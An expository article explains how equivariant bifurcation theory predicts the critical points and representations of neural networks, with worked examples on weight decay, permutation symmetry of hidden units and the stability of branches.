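# Symmetry-Breaking Bifurcation Theory as a Predictor of Neural Network Representations

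## What is being predicted, and why would symmetry help?

Equivariant bifurcation theory is a branch of mathematics that studies how symmetric systems lose their symmetry. Mathematicians and physicists developed it largely to explain patterns. For example, a thin layer of fluid heated from below looks the same everywhere until the heating passes a threshold, when rolls or hexagons of moving fluid appear. The theory uses the symmetry of the uniform layer to derive a short list of patterns that can form, and this list depends surprisingly little on which fluid is used.

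Artificial neural networks have symmetries too. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Relabelling the network's internal units or transforming its inputs often leaves the loss unchanged. Trained networks also tend to end up in a limited number of recognisable arrangements. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that must compress several input features into two dimensions. The directions representing these features pointed to the corners of regular polygons. During training, the loss levelled off at plateaus, then dropped suddenly as the directions rearranged. If symmetry explains these arrangements, one might be able to list them before training the network.

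### Networks, losses and configurations

A two-layer network turns an input x, a list of d numbers, into an output by the formula

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x).

Each term is one hidden unit. The unit multiplies the input by its incoming weights wᵢ, adds up the results, and applies an activation function σ to the sum. It then multiplies this value by an outgoing weight aᵢ and adds it to the output. Common choices for σ are the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The values σ(wᵢ·x) are the hidden activations, and the way they encode the inputs is the network's internal representation.

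All the weights together form one long list θ, a point in a parameter space of m(d+1) dimensions. The loss L(θ) is a function on this space, typically the average squared difference between f(x) and the desired output y. Gradient descent starts at some random θ and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L is the gradient, the list of slopes of L, and η is the step size. Theorists usually study the limit of infinitely small steps, gradient flow, in which θ moves continuously with velocity −∇L(θ).

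Gradient flow can stop only at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, describes the curvature there. If all its eigenvalues are positive, the point is a local minimum and nearby trajectories converge to it. If an eigenvalue is negative, the loss curves downwards in some direction, and a trajectory near the point eventually leaves along that direction. A point with both positive and negative eigenvalues is a saddle. Zero eigenvalues, of which symmetric losses have many, do not by themselves show whether the loss rises, falls or stays flat in the corresponding directions.

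A theory should predict a configuration, which is an arrangement of hidden-unit weights or feature directions, counted once for all its relabelled copies. The weights themselves are a poor target because a network with ten different hidden units has 10! = 3,628,800 copies that differ only in the order of the units. Chen and colleagues count polygons as configurations, so turning a pentagon by ten degrees, or exchanging the features at two of its corners, gives the same configuration. The hope is that this way of counting leaves only a short, discrete list of possible configurations.

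### The symmetries of a loss

A symmetry of the loss is an invertible transformation g of the parameters with L(gθ) = L(θ) for every θ. Applying one symmetry after another gives a symmetry, and the inverse of a symmetry is also a symmetry, so they form a group, called the symmetry group of the loss. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the known cases. The table lists those that matter most for what follows.

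| Symmetry | Where it occurs | Transformation | Small example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Hidden units with the same activation function | exchange (aᵢ, wᵢ) and (aⱼ, wⱼ) | 3σ(x) + 5σ(2x) = 5σ(2x) + 3σ(x) |
| Sign flip | Odd activation functions such as tanh | (aᵢ, wᵢ) → (−aᵢ, −wᵢ) | −3 tanh(−2x) = 3 tanh(2x) |
| Rescaling | ReLU units | (aᵢ, wᵢ) → (aᵢ/c, cwᵢ) for any c > 0 | 3 ReLU(2x) = ReLU(6x) |
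| Rotation or other change of basis | Two adjacent linear layers W₂W₁ | (W₂, W₁) → (W₂G⁻¹, GW₁), G invertible | rotate the hidden layer, then rotate it back |
| Query–key change | Each attention head of a transformer | (W_Q, W_K) → (W_QG⁻¹, W_KGᵀ), G invertible | halve all queries and double all keys |
| Data or task symmetry | Inputs and targets whose distribution an orthogonal map R preserves | wᵢ → Rwᵢ for every unit | target x₁ + x₂ with interchangeable inputs: swap the two coordinates of each wᵢ |

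A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, uses attention heads to determine how strongly one position in a text should draw on another. A head computes a query vector for the one position and a key vector for the other, and uses them only through their inner product. The two weight matrices enter that product as W_QW_Kᵀ, which the substitution in the table's attention entry leaves unchanged because G and G⁻¹ cancel. A transformer also has symmetries that reorder the heads of a layer or change the basis in which a head passes its result to the output matrix.

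Permutations and sign flips form finite groups, which produce separate copies of a critical point in parameter space. Rescalings and changes of basis are continuous, and they turn a critical point into a connected family along which the loss is constant and the Hessian has zero eigenvalues. The distinction matters in practice because many training recipes add weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights. Permutations, sign flips and rotations leave this penalty unchanged, but rescaling can change it. The two ReLU units in the table compute the same function, yet the sum of squares is 3² + 2² = 13 for one and 1² + 6² = 37 for the other. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) makes the same observation for linear layers, where any amount of weight decay reduces the symmetry group from all invertible matrices G to the orthogonal ones, which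 are the rotations and reflections. This loss of symmetry in the problem itself is called forced symmetry breaking.

Data symmetry differs in kind from the other rows because it changes the function f. Permuting hidden units leaves f unchanged on every input, but rotating all the wᵢ preserves only the average loss. The loss is preserved because the rotated network makes the same errors on rotated inputs as the original made on the original inputs. This requires averaging over a distribution that has the symmetry, and a thousand random training examples usually have it only approximately.

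Predictions based only on the network's symmetries can miss structure that depends on symmetries in the data. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, analysed a three-layer ReLU network that has to distinguish two clouds of points centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Swapping the two coordinates leaves this distribution unchanged. At a typical member of one family of global minima, once the biases are removed, a group of sixteen transformations preserves the Hessian and forces its nonzero eigenvalues to come in equal pairs. The permutation and rescaling symmetries of the hidden units do not predict this pairing, because only the identity leaves the weights at such a minimum unchanged. Arjevani derives the Hessian's invariances by combining the coordinate swap in the data with symmetries of the network's first derivative at those weights.

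The list of weight symmetries is also not always complete. Mathematicians have proved that, under mild conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function differ only by permutations and sign flips. ReLU networks can have additional, hidden redundancy. Zhao, Walters and Yu give the example of a single unit ReLU(ax + b), which outputs zero when a = 0 and b is either 0 or −1, although no rescaling turns one setting into the other. A prediction from symmetry can therefore use only the symmetries identified so far, and some of these may hold only approximately in deep networks.

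### Three hidden units

In a network with three hidden units, for example, each unit can be written as a pair p = (a, w), so a parameter setting θ is a triple of pairs. The six permutations of three objects form a group. This group acts on the parameter space, meaning that each element g sends every θ to a point gθ, the identity leaves every θ unchanged, and applying h and then g has the same effect as applying the product gh.

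The orbit of θ is the set of points to which the group can move θ. The isotropy subgroup of θ consists of the group elements that leave θ unchanged, so it measures how much symmetry θ keeps. The fixed-point subspace of a subgroup is the set of points that every element of the subgroup leaves unchanged. For three units there are three cases.

| Weights of the three units | Isotropy subgroup | Points in the orbit | Dimension of its fixed-point subspace |
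|---|---|---|---|
| (p, q, r), all different | identity only | 6 | 3(d+1), the whole space |
| (p, p, r), two equal | identity and the swap of the equal units | 3 | 2(d+1) |
| (p, p, p), all equal | all six permutations | 1 | d+1 |

The size of the orbit times the size of the isotropy subgroup is always six, the size of the group. The table omits the subgroup of cyclic shifts, which move unit 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. These shifts leave a point in place only if all three units are equal, and then the swaps leave it in place too. So no network of this kind is symmetric under the shifts but not under the swaps. This is a first example of what symmetry can rule out without any knowledge of the data.

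Fixed-point subspaces matter because exact gradient flow cannot leave them. Suppose g is an orthogonal linear map, as every permutation of coordinates is, and L(gθ) = L(θ). Differentiating both sides with the chain rule gives gᵀ∇L(gθ) = ∇L(θ), and since gᵀ is the inverse of g,

∇L(gθ) = g∇L(θ).

The gradient is equivariant, meaning that transforming the point transforms the gradient in the same way: ∇L(gθ) = g∇L(θ). If gθ = θ, then ∇L(θ) = g∇L(θ), so the gradient also lies in the fixed-point subspace. A trajectory that starts in this subspace therefore stays in it. For example, two hidden units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they remain identical throughout training.

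Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025) turn this into a general theory in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*. They define a structural invariant manifold as a smooth set of parameters that gradient flow cannot leave, whatever the training data and loss function. Symmetry produces many such sets, and they prove that it produces all of them for two-layer networks with a generic smooth activation function. If the three units use the sigmoid function 1/(1+e⁻ᶻ), every structural invariant manifold comes from four basic ones (units 1 and 2 equal, units 2 and 3 equal, units 1 and 3 equal, all three equal) through unions, intersections and complements. The theorem requires an activation function that equals its power series around each point, so it does not cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

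The argument depends on the symmetry being orthogonal. Zhao, Luo and Zhang give a counterexample with two parameters, the model f(x) = (θ₁ − θ₂)x and the map that sends (θ₁, θ₂) to (θ₁ + θ₂, 2θ₂). The map leaves f unchanged, and its fixed points form the line θ₂ = 0. But the gradient of f is (x, −x), which has a component along θ₂ that pushes the trajectory off the line. Continuous symmetries also constrain gradient flow by conserving certain quantities. In a ReLU network without weight decay, for example, aᵢ² minus the squared length of wᵢ stays constant. Such constraints confine the flow to curved surfaces, but training with finite steps drifts away from them.

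Flat fixed-point subspaces are more robust. Gradient descent that starts in one stays in it, and so does stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few random examples at each step. In one experiment, Zhao, Luo and Zhang gave the first two units of a network with 100 hidden units the same starting weights and trained it on a fresh random example at every step. After 2,000 steps, the distance between the two units was still below 10⁻⁵⁰ under each of three loss functions. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* includes a similar case, in which two-layer ReLU networks whose initial weights share a symmetry of the training data keep that symmetry throughout gradient descent.

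Fixed-point subspaces influence training nearby, even though nobody deliberately initialises a network with identical units and a random start lands exactly on such a subspace with probability zero. By continuity, weights close to a subspace move away from it slowly, so a nearly symmetric network stays nearly symmetric for a long time. Zhao, Luo and Zhang tested this with two hidden units whose starting weights differed by 10⁻¹, 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵, learning a target that a single unit can compute. For the two smaller differences, the units separated slowly. The network starting at 10⁻⁵ also predicted new inputs well, although it had six parameters and only four training examples. For much of training, it behaved like a one-unit network with three parameters. The experiment is very small, but it illustrates why highly symmetric points may matter to networks that are never exactly symmetric.

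Symmetry also makes critical points easier to find. The gradient at a symmetric point lies inside the fixed-point subspace, so any critical point of the loss restricted to that subspace is a critical point of the full loss. One can therefore search for critical points with all three units equal in d+1 dimensions instead of 3(d+1). The Hessian is then needed to determine whether such a point is a minimum or a saddle in the full space.

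The Hessian, too, has a restricted form. In a network with one input and three equal units whose outgoing weights are held fixed, the Hessian covers only the three incoming weights. By symmetry, all its diagonal entries equal some number α and all its off-diagonal entries equal some β. Its eigenvalues are α + 2β, for the direction in which the three weights move together, and α − β, which occurs twice, for the directions in which they separate. If changing conditions push α − β below zero, two independent directions become unstable together, and this number does not depend on the data. In general, the group's irreducible representations, the smallest building blocks of its linear action, determine such multiplicities, and branching theorems then list which partly symmetric configurations can emerge.

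### One bifurcation in full

The simplest network that shows a loss of symmetry has one input, one output and a single linear hidden unit, with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v. It multiplies its input by uv. Let the correct factor be s > 0, let the inputs have average square 1, and add weight decay of strength γ > 0. The loss is, apart from a constant,

L(u, v) = ½(s − uv)² + (γ/2)(u² + v²).

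Changing both signs, (u, v) → (−u, −v), leaves it unchanged. The origin is the only point that this symmetry leaves in place, and it is always a critical point. The Hessian there has γ in both diagonal entries and −s in both off-diagonal ones, so its eigenvalues are

γ − s, in the direction u = v, and γ + s, in the direction u = −v.

As long as the weight decay γ exceeds s, both eigenvalues are positive and the origin is a minimum. The network outputs zero, and training keeps it there. When γ falls below s, the first eigenvalue becomes negative and the origin becomes a saddle.

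To find what replaces it, set the gradient to zero. Adding and subtracting the two resulting equations gives

(u + v)(γ − s + uv) = 0 and (u − v)(γ + s − uv) = 0.

A nonzero solution with u = −v would need γ + s + u² = 0, which is impossible. A solution with u different from both v and −v would need γ = 0. That leaves u = v with u² = s − γ, hence

u = v = ±√(s − γ),

which exists exactly when γ < s. At these two points the Hessian has eigenvalues 2(s − γ) and 2γ, both positive, so they are minima.

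When s = 1 and γ = 0.2, the eigenvalues at the origin are −0.8 and 1.2, and the loss there is 0.5. The new minima are at u = v = ±0.894, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4 and a loss of 0.18. The network multiplies its input by 0.8. The correct factor is 1, and the difference equals the weight decay. At γ = 0.9, the minima are at u = v = ±0.316 and the factor is 0.1. At γ = 1.2, the origin is the only minimum.

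This is a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of critical points as a control parameter, here γ, varies. It is called a pitchfork because plotting u against γ gives one branch that splits into three. The two new minima form a single orbit under the sign change, so they count as one configuration. This is also an instance of spontaneous symmetry breaking, because the loss is still symmetric under the sign change but neither new minimum is. The loss also stays the same when u and v are swapped, and the new minima keep this symmetry because they have u = v.

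The formula also holds in larger linear networks. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved that with one hidden layer and a single output, the transition happens exactly when the weight decay equals the strength of the correlation between input and target, whatever the network's width. In their simulation the threshold was near 0.45, close to the theoretical value, and the weights grew from zero as the square root of the distance to it, as in √(s − γ). With several outputs, Ladewig and colleagues derived a separate threshold for each independent input–output direction. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) reports a corresponding numerical result for a product of two 5-by-5 matrices, in which the strength of each direction fell linearly with weight decay and vanished when weight decay reached that direction's strength in the target. In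 an attention head, W_QW_Kᵀ is also a product of two matrices.

In a deeper network that multiplies its input by three weights in a row, only weight decay contributes a quadratic term to the loss near the origin, so the origin remains a local minimum for every γ > 0. Nonzero solutions therefore have to appear at a distance from it. For s = 1, the formulas of Ladewig and colleagues show these solutions first appearing at γ ≈ 0.47 as γ decreases, but the solutions' loss drops below that of the origin only at γ ≈ 0.40. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes how, below γ ≈ 0.47, a network can remain trapped in the worse of two stable states, with its behavior depending on its history. A symmetric loss and a changing control parameter thus do not guarantee a gradual pitchfork, because the type of transition also depends on which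 terms the loss contains.

The control parameter can be weight decay, but it can also be the network's width, the rarity of its input features or the shape of its activation function. *Nonlinear Dynamics In Optimization Landscape of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025), for instance, varies the slope that a leaky ReLU applies to negative inputs. It uses a topological count of critical points to detect branches and the symmetry they keep.

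### A changing landscape and a moving trajectory

Writers on neural networks use "phase transition" and "symmetry breaking" for two processes that are easy to confuse. In a bifurcation, changing the control parameter γ changes the landscape, and minima appear or disappear. In ordinary training, γ, the data and the architecture are fixed, so the landscape stays the same and only the network's parameters move across it.

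The toy network shows how alike the two can look. Keep s = 1 and γ = 0.2 throughout, and start gradient flow close to the saddle, at u = v = 0.01. Along the line u = v the weight obeys

du/dt = 0.8u − u³.

u starts tiny and at first grows at a rate proportional to its size, while the loss stays close to 0.5. The weight reaches half its final size around time 5, and the loss settles at 0.18 shortly afterwards. Starting u at 0.0001, a hundred times closer to zero, delays the drop to about time 10.7. No bifurcation takes place, even though the loss plateaus and then falls suddenly and the solution loses its sign symmetry. The trajectory leaves a saddle that was there from the beginning.

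The two processes are easy to confuse because they involve the same critical points. Ladewig and colleagues describe their transitions under weight decay as a static counterpart of training without it. In linear networks with two or more hidden layers, weak weight decay turns certain saddles into local minima where a trajectory can stop. Without weight decay, a trajectory that starts near zero can pass close to those saddles as the loss falls. We may well learn something about the stages of training from a list of branches, but this isn't guaranteed, because a trajectory can miss a saddle altogether or pass several in an order the list doesn't specify.

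In their polygon model, Chen and colleagues consider both training and the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weights after seeing n examples. As n grows, the posterior can jump from one polygon to another, so sample size acts as a control parameter. They hypothesize that a jump of this kind underlies each sudden transition in training. Their experiments show that the two processes involve the same polygons and the same drift from simple, high-loss arrangements to complex, low-loss ones, but they don't show that one process explains the other.

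A theory based on symmetry therefore has two questions to answer. The first is which critical points, and in particular which stable ones, can exist for a given architecture, task and setting of the control parameters. The second is which of them training reaches, and in what order. Success with one question is not evidence of success with the other. In the toy network, symmetry answers much of the first question, because the mirror image of any nonzero minimum must also be a minimum. Where training ends depends on where it starts. If u + v is initially positive, gradient flow ends at the positive minimum, and if it is initially negative, the flow ends at the negative one. If u = −v exactly, the flow converges to the saddle at the origin.

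## What does bifurcation theory with symmetry predict, and under which assumptions?

The two-weight network in the previous section was small enough to solve by hand, but nobody can list all the critical points of a large network that way. Bifurcation theory with symmetry predicts only the critical points that appear next to a symmetric one as it loses stability. These predictions follow from the symmetry group and a few conditions that hold for all but exceptional loss functions with that symmetry. Mathematicians call such results generic. They describe the existence and stability of critical points, not the path that training takes.

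The method has six steps.

1. Choose a critical point with a large isotropy subgroup Γ, such as a network whose hidden units are all equal.
2. Split the space of small weight changes by its isotypic decomposition, that is, into blocks that each consist of copies of one irreducible group representation of Γ.
3. Vary the control parameter and find the block in which an eigenvalue of the Hessian first reaches zero.
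4. Reduce the problem to one equation for each direction in which the Hessian has become flat.
5. Solve the reduced equations for branches, with the help of fixed-point subspaces.
6. Compute the eigenvalues along each branch to find out which branches are stable.

Step 3 needs numbers from the loss itself. Much of the rest depends only on Γ.

### Splitting the Hessian

If a layer has m hidden units, n interchangeable inputs, and outgoing weights that are fixed and equal, permuting the rows or columns of its m×n matrix of incoming weights leaves the loss unchanged. The symmetry group is Sₘ × Sₙ, where Sₙ is the group of all permutations of n objects. Franci, Golubitsky and colleagues (2022) work out this case in *Breaking indecision in multi-agent, multi-option dynamics*, where the rows are agents, such as scouting honeybees, and the columns are options, such as nest sites. The algebra depends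 only on the group, so it also applies to weights.

At a critical point where all mn weights are equal, the Hessian contains only four different numbers: α on the diagonal, β for two weights of the same unit, κ for two weights on the same input, and δ for two weights that share neither. Weight space splits into four subspaces, and the Hessian has a single eigenvalue on each.

| Change in the weights | Directions | With 3 units and 4 inputs | Eigenvalue of the Hessian |
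|---|---|---|---|
| All weights change equally | 1 | 1 | α + (n−1)β + (m−1)κ + (m−1)(n−1)δ |
| All units shift weight between inputs in the same way | n−1 | 3 | α − β + (m−1)(κ − δ) |
| Some units gain weight and others lose it, equally on all inputs | m−1 | 2 | α − κ + (n−1)(β − δ) |
| Units shift weight towards different inputs | (m−1)(n−1) | 6 | α − β − κ + δ |

Without symmetry, a 12-by-12 Hessian could have 78 different entries and 12 different eigenvalues. If α = 1, β = 0.2, κ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the eigenvalues are 3.2, 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4. Lowering α by 0.4 would reduce the eigenvalue for all six directions in the last row to zero at once, and the units would begin to specialise.

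Each block has a single eigenvalue. The Hessian at the symmetric point commutes with every element of Γ, so Γ preserves each of the Hessian's eigenspaces. Each block is an irreducible representation of Γ, which means it contains no smaller nonzero subspace that Γ preserves, so an eigenspace inside the block must fill it.

The analysis is slightly more complicated when the same irreducible group representation occurs several times. In the network with three hidden units and d+1 free weights per unit, the directions in which the units differ form d+1 copies of the same two-dimensional irreducible representation. Symmetry reduces the Hessian on these directions to a (d+1)×(d+1) matrix, each of whose eigenvalues occurs twice in the full Hessian. Typically only one eigenvalue of the smaller matrix reaches zero at a time, so two directions become flat. Zero eigenvalues that come from continuous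 symmetries do not indicate a bifurcation, so one has to exclude those directions first.

Franci and colleagues note that any of the four blocks can become flat first if the coefficients are right, so symmetry alone does not determine which one does. If it is the block in which all weights change equally, no symmetry breaks, and typically two fully symmetric states merge and disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation.

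### Reducing the equations

Near the bifurcation, the remaining directions still have nonzero curvature. Setting the gradient to zero in those directions therefore fixes their coordinates as functions of the flat ones. Substituting these functions into the remaining equations leaves one equation per flat direction. Mathematicians call this Lyapunov–Schmidt reduction. The centre manifold theorem does the same job for moving trajectories, and Faye (2011), in *An introduction to bifurcation theory*, illustrates it with the system

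dx/dt = xy, dy/dt = −y − x².

Near the origin, y relaxes quickly, while x has no linear term. Because y settles close to −x², dx/dt ≈ −x³, and x drifts slowly back to zero. Setting y = 0 would miss this drift and suggest that x stays constant. The coefficient that decides stability comes from the eliminated variable y. In a real network, thousands of eliminated weights contribute to such coefficients, so setting them to zero could give the wrong stability.

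Both reductions preserve symmetry. Faye's system keeps its form when x changes sign, and so does the equation dx/dt = −x³. In general, the reduced equations are equivariant under the action of Γ on the flat directions. If the original system is gradient flow on a loss, Lyapunov–Schmidt reduction gives the gradient of a loss with one variable per flat direction.

From here on, λ is the negative of the Hessian's eigenvalue in the critical block, so the symmetric state is stable when λ < 0 and unstable when λ > 0. In the two-weight network, λ = s − γ.

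### When a branch must exist

A straight rod with a square cross-section, compressed from its ends, can buckle parallel to its sides or along a diagonal. *Bifurcation in two-dimensional fixed point subspaces* (Matthews, 2018) uses this example to introduce the equivariant branching lemma, which Vanderbauwhede and Cicogna published in 1980 and 1981. The rod's sideways displacement is a point in a plane, and the eight symmetries of the square act on that plane. Each reflection leaves one line in place, and each such line carries a branch of buckled states.

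The lemma has four hypotheses.

- Γ is compact and acts linearly. Finite groups and rotation groups are compact, but the group of all positive rescalings is not.
- The reduced equations are smooth and equivariant, and Γ acts on the flat directions non-trivially and absolutely irreducibly. This means that the only linear maps commuting with Γ are multiples of the identity.
- As the control parameter varies, λ passes through zero at nonzero speed.
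- Σ is an isotropy subgroup whose fixed-point subspace within the flat directions is one-dimensional.

Under these assumptions, exactly one curve of nonzero solutions with symmetry Σ passes through the bifurcation point. These subgroups and their branches are called axial.

The proof relies on the fixed-point subspace of Σ being a line. Equivariance keeps the equations on that line, so only one equation F(r, λ) = 0 in one coordinate r remains. The origin r = 0 always solves it, because the origin is the only point fixed by all of Γ. F therefore factors as F(r, λ) = r·h(r, λ), with h(0, λ) = λ, and nonzero solutions satisfy h = 0. Since h has slope 1 in λ at the origin, the implicit function theorem gives a solution λ = Λ(r) for every small r. *Pattern formation for the Swift-Hohenberg equation on the hyperbolic plane* (2013) uses the same argument in a much less familiar geometry. The argument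 needs only one fact about the dynamics, that λ crosses zero. It fails on a fixed-point plane, because one cannot divide two equations in two unknowns by a common factor r.

The curve has two halves, r > 0 and r < 0, and Faye explains how the group Γ relates them. If some element of Γ reverses the line, the halves are copies of each other and lie on the same side of λ = 0. This is a pitchfork bifurcation, as in the two-weight network. If no element reverses the line, Λ usually starts with a linear term, so one half exists for λ < 0 and the other for λ > 0. This is a transcritical bifurcation, and its halves are different configurations.

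A variant for losses does not require irreducibility. *Fixed-space indices and symmetry breaking in variational problems* (2026) restricts the Hessian to the fixed-point subspace of a subgroup H. If a single eigenvalue of the restricted Hessian crosses zero at nonzero speed, a smooth curve of critical points with exactly the symmetry H appears. This helps when two blocks happen to become flat together.

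### Three interchangeable units

Suppose three hidden units start equal and lose stability to changes in which they differ. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be their deviations from the common value, with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0. These triples form a plane, the standard group representation of S₃. A single complex number describes a point in it:

z = x₁ + ωx₂ + ω²x₃, with ω = e^(2πi/3).

The two cyclic shifts of the units rotate z by 120 degrees in opposite directions, and exchanging units 2 and 3 replaces z with its complex conjugate z̄. So S₃ acts on the plane as the symmetry group of an equilateral triangle.

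These symmetries almost determine the reduced equation. The linear term must be λz. There are three candidates for a quadratic term, z², zz̄ and z̄². When z turns by 120 degrees the term has to turn by 120 degrees too. But z² turns by 240 degrees and zz̄ does not turn at all. Only z̄² works, since it turns by −240 degrees, which is the same as 120. The exchange of units makes its coefficient real, and a change of scale makes it 1, provided it is not zero. Up to quadratic order, then, every loss with this symmetry leads to the same equation,

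ż = λz + z̄²,

where ż is the rate of change of z.

A nonzero equilibrium satisfies z̄² = −λz. Comparing the sizes of the two sides gives |z| = |λ|. Multiplying both sides by z̄ then gives z̄³ = −λ³, so

z = −λ, z = −λω or z = −λω².

Each nonzero λ has three nonzero solutions, so there are six branches, three on each side of λ = 0. At z = −λ the deviations are x = (−2λ/3, λ/3, λ/3), so one unit lies above the other two when λ is negative and below them when λ is positive. The six branches are therefore two configurations, each with three copies that differ only in how the units are labelled.

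To check stability, set z = −λ + p + iq with p and q small. The linear part of the equation becomes

dp/dt = −λp, dq/dt = 3λq.

The eigenvalues −λ and 3λ have opposite signs for either sign of λ, so every branch consists of saddles. The lemma correctly predicts the configurations, but training cannot settle in any of them near the bifurcation.

The reduced loss is −½λ|z|² − ⅓Re(z³), where Re denotes the real part. For λ < 0, the symmetric state is a local minimum in a small basin with three saddles on its boundary, each |λ|³/6 higher than the minimum. This barrier is 0.0045 at λ = −0.3 and about 0.00017 at λ = −0.1. As λ approaches zero from below, the saddles move into the minimum and the basin vanishes. For λ > 0, the symmetric state is a local maximum in this plane, again surrounded by three saddles, and there is no nearby minimum where a trajectory leaving it could settle.

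### From three units to n

For n units, Sₙ acts on the lists x₁, …, xₙ that sum to zero. Up to a scale factor, the reduced equation to quadratic order is

dxᵢ/dt = λxᵢ + xᵢ² − (average of all xⱼ²).

At an equilibrium, every xᵢ solves the same quadratic equation t² + λt = c, where c is the average of the squares. A quadratic has at most two roots, so the units take at most two values. Every branch therefore splits the n units into a group of p and a group of q = n − p. Inside each group all units agree. The two roots add up to −λ and the deviations sum to zero, which for p ≠ q gives

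−λq/(q − p) for the p units and λp/(q − p) for the q units.

One unit against two gives −2λ and λ, the same pattern as before on a different scale.

Each branch corresponds to a split of the n units into two non-empty groups, and there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 such splits. If n is odd, each split contributes one branch on each side of λ = 0, so there are 2ⁿ − 2 branches. With 17 units, that makes 131,070. Up to relabelling of the units, there are only eight kinds of split, from 1 against 16 to 8 against 9, with two configurations each. Field and Richardson classified these branches around 1990, and *Equivariant bifurcation, quadratic equivariants, and symmetry breaking for the standard representation* (Arjevani and Field, 2021) builds on their classification. For this group representation, all generic branches are axial, so the branching lemma gives all of them.

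The eigenvalues determine the stability of each branch. Let p be the size of the smaller group. The eigenvalue along the branch is −λ. Changes that pull the p units apart from one another have eigenvalue −λn/(q − p), with multiplicity p − 1. Changes that pull the q units apart have eigenvalue +λn/(q − p), with multiplicity q − 1. A branch therefore has q − 1 unstable directions for λ > 0 and p for λ < 0. Neither number is zero, so all 2ⁿ − 2 branches are saddles. Arjevani and Field observe that, in high dimensions, the saddles that cluster around the symmetric minimum just before the bifurcation make it "increasingly invisible" to trajectories that start far away.

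When n is even, p can equal q. The formulas above then divide by zero, and the branches depend on third-order terms. For four units, adding a term −xᵢ³ to each equation, and again subtracting the average so that the deviations still sum to zero, gives states with two units at √λ and two at −√λ. These states exist only for λ > 0. They form pitchforks because exchanging the two pairs reverses the sign of every deviation. Of the fourteen branches, four lie on the side λ < 0 and ten on the side λ > 0. If the cubic term had the opposite sign, ten would lie on the side λ < 0 and four on the side λ > 0.

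### Why quadratic terms leave no stable branch nearby

Saddles also arise for symmetry groups other than Sₙ. Ihrig and Golubitsky proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, no stable non-trivial branch emerges from the bifurcation if the reduced equations contain quadratic terms. The crucial condition was that the branches are axial, which Chossat, Lauterbach and Melbourne removed in 1990. Their proof used a tool that works for analytic equations but not for all smooth ones. Arjevani and Field replaced that tool and sharpened the result for the gradient case: if Γ is finite and acts absolutely irreducibly, and its non-zero quadratic equivariant terms are all gradients, then generically every non-trivial branch consists of saddles.

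The equation has the form ż = λz + Q(z), where Q is a homogeneous quadratic function. At a nonzero equilibrium, Q(z) = −λz. Because Q is homogeneous of degree two, applying its derivative matrix DQ(z) to z gives 2Q(z) = −2λz. The linearised equation therefore has the eigenvalue λ − 2λ = −λ along the branch.

The trace of DQ(z) is a linear function of z that is invariant under Γ, and for a non-trivial irreducible action the only such function is zero. In m flat directions, the eigenvalues of the linearised equation therefore add up to mλ. One of them is −λ, so the others add up to (m + 1)λ, and at least one has the same sign as λ. The solution is therefore a saddle, with at least one positive and one negative eigenvalue. For three units, m is 2 and the eigenvalues are −λ and 3λ, which add up to 2λ. Cubic terms change these eigenvalues only by order λ², which is negligible close to the bifurcation.

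Branches along which Q vanishes need a separate argument, which the even split of four units illustrates. With the cubic term above, separating the two units within one pair has eigenvalue −2λ + 2√λ, and separating those within the other has eigenvalue −2λ − 2√λ. When λ is small, √λ is much larger than λ, so the eigenvalues have opposite signs.

The theorem applies only if quadratic terms are present, and the group often determines whether they are. If some element of Γ reverses all the flat directions at once, as the sign change did in the two-weight network, Q must vanish and small stable branches become possible. The specialisation block in the table above consists of matrices whose rows and columns all sum to zero. Arjevani and Field show that such matrices admit quadratic terms exactly when there are at least three rows and at least three columns. With three units and four inputs, specialisation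 from equal weights should therefore generically begin with a jump. With two units, exchanging them reverses the whole block, so specialisation can set in gradually. Quadratic terms of the same kind explain why hexagons in a heated fluid can appear suddenly.

### Where the system goes instead

A trajectory that leaves the symmetric state has to end somewhere, and higher-order terms determine where. For three units the next term is −|z|²z, which gives

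ż = λz + z̄² − |z|²z.

On the real axis, where units 2 and 3 agree, nonzero equilibria satisfy λ = r² − r. Each has the eigenvalues r(1 − 2r) along the axis and −3r across it, so those with r > ½ are stable. These stable equilibria appear at λ = −¼, at a distance of ½ from the symmetric state, which is still stable there. Above λ = −2/9, they have lower loss than the symmetric state. At λ = 0, the symmetric state stops being a minimum, and the system jumps to r = 1 or to one of its two copies. If λ then decreases, the system stays on the distant branch until λ = −¼, where it returns to the symmetric state. Between λ = −¼ and λ = 0, the system's state therefore depends on its history.

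The stable state still has one unit above two equal ones, so the symmetry analysis predicts the right kind of configuration even though its calculation holds only near the bifurcation. The prediction holds because the stable states lie on the continuation of a branch of saddles, which turns back at λ = −¼ and gains stability there. Franci and colleagues describe the same behaviour in their decision model, where the system jumps to a branch that has regained stability away from the bifurcation. Such agreement is not guaranteed in general, because a distant minimum may not lie on any branch that starts at the symmetric state. Arjevani and Field caution that stable states created by adding higher-order terms are not part of the bifurcation at λ = 0.

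The size of the jump depends on the coefficients. If we replace the last two terms with az̄² − b|z|²z, where a and b are positive, the jump has length a/b and the distant states first appear at λ = −a²/(4b). For a = 0.1 and b = 1, the jump is only 0.1, and both states are stable over a range of λ only 0.0025 wide. An experimenter could easily mistake this for a gradual transition.

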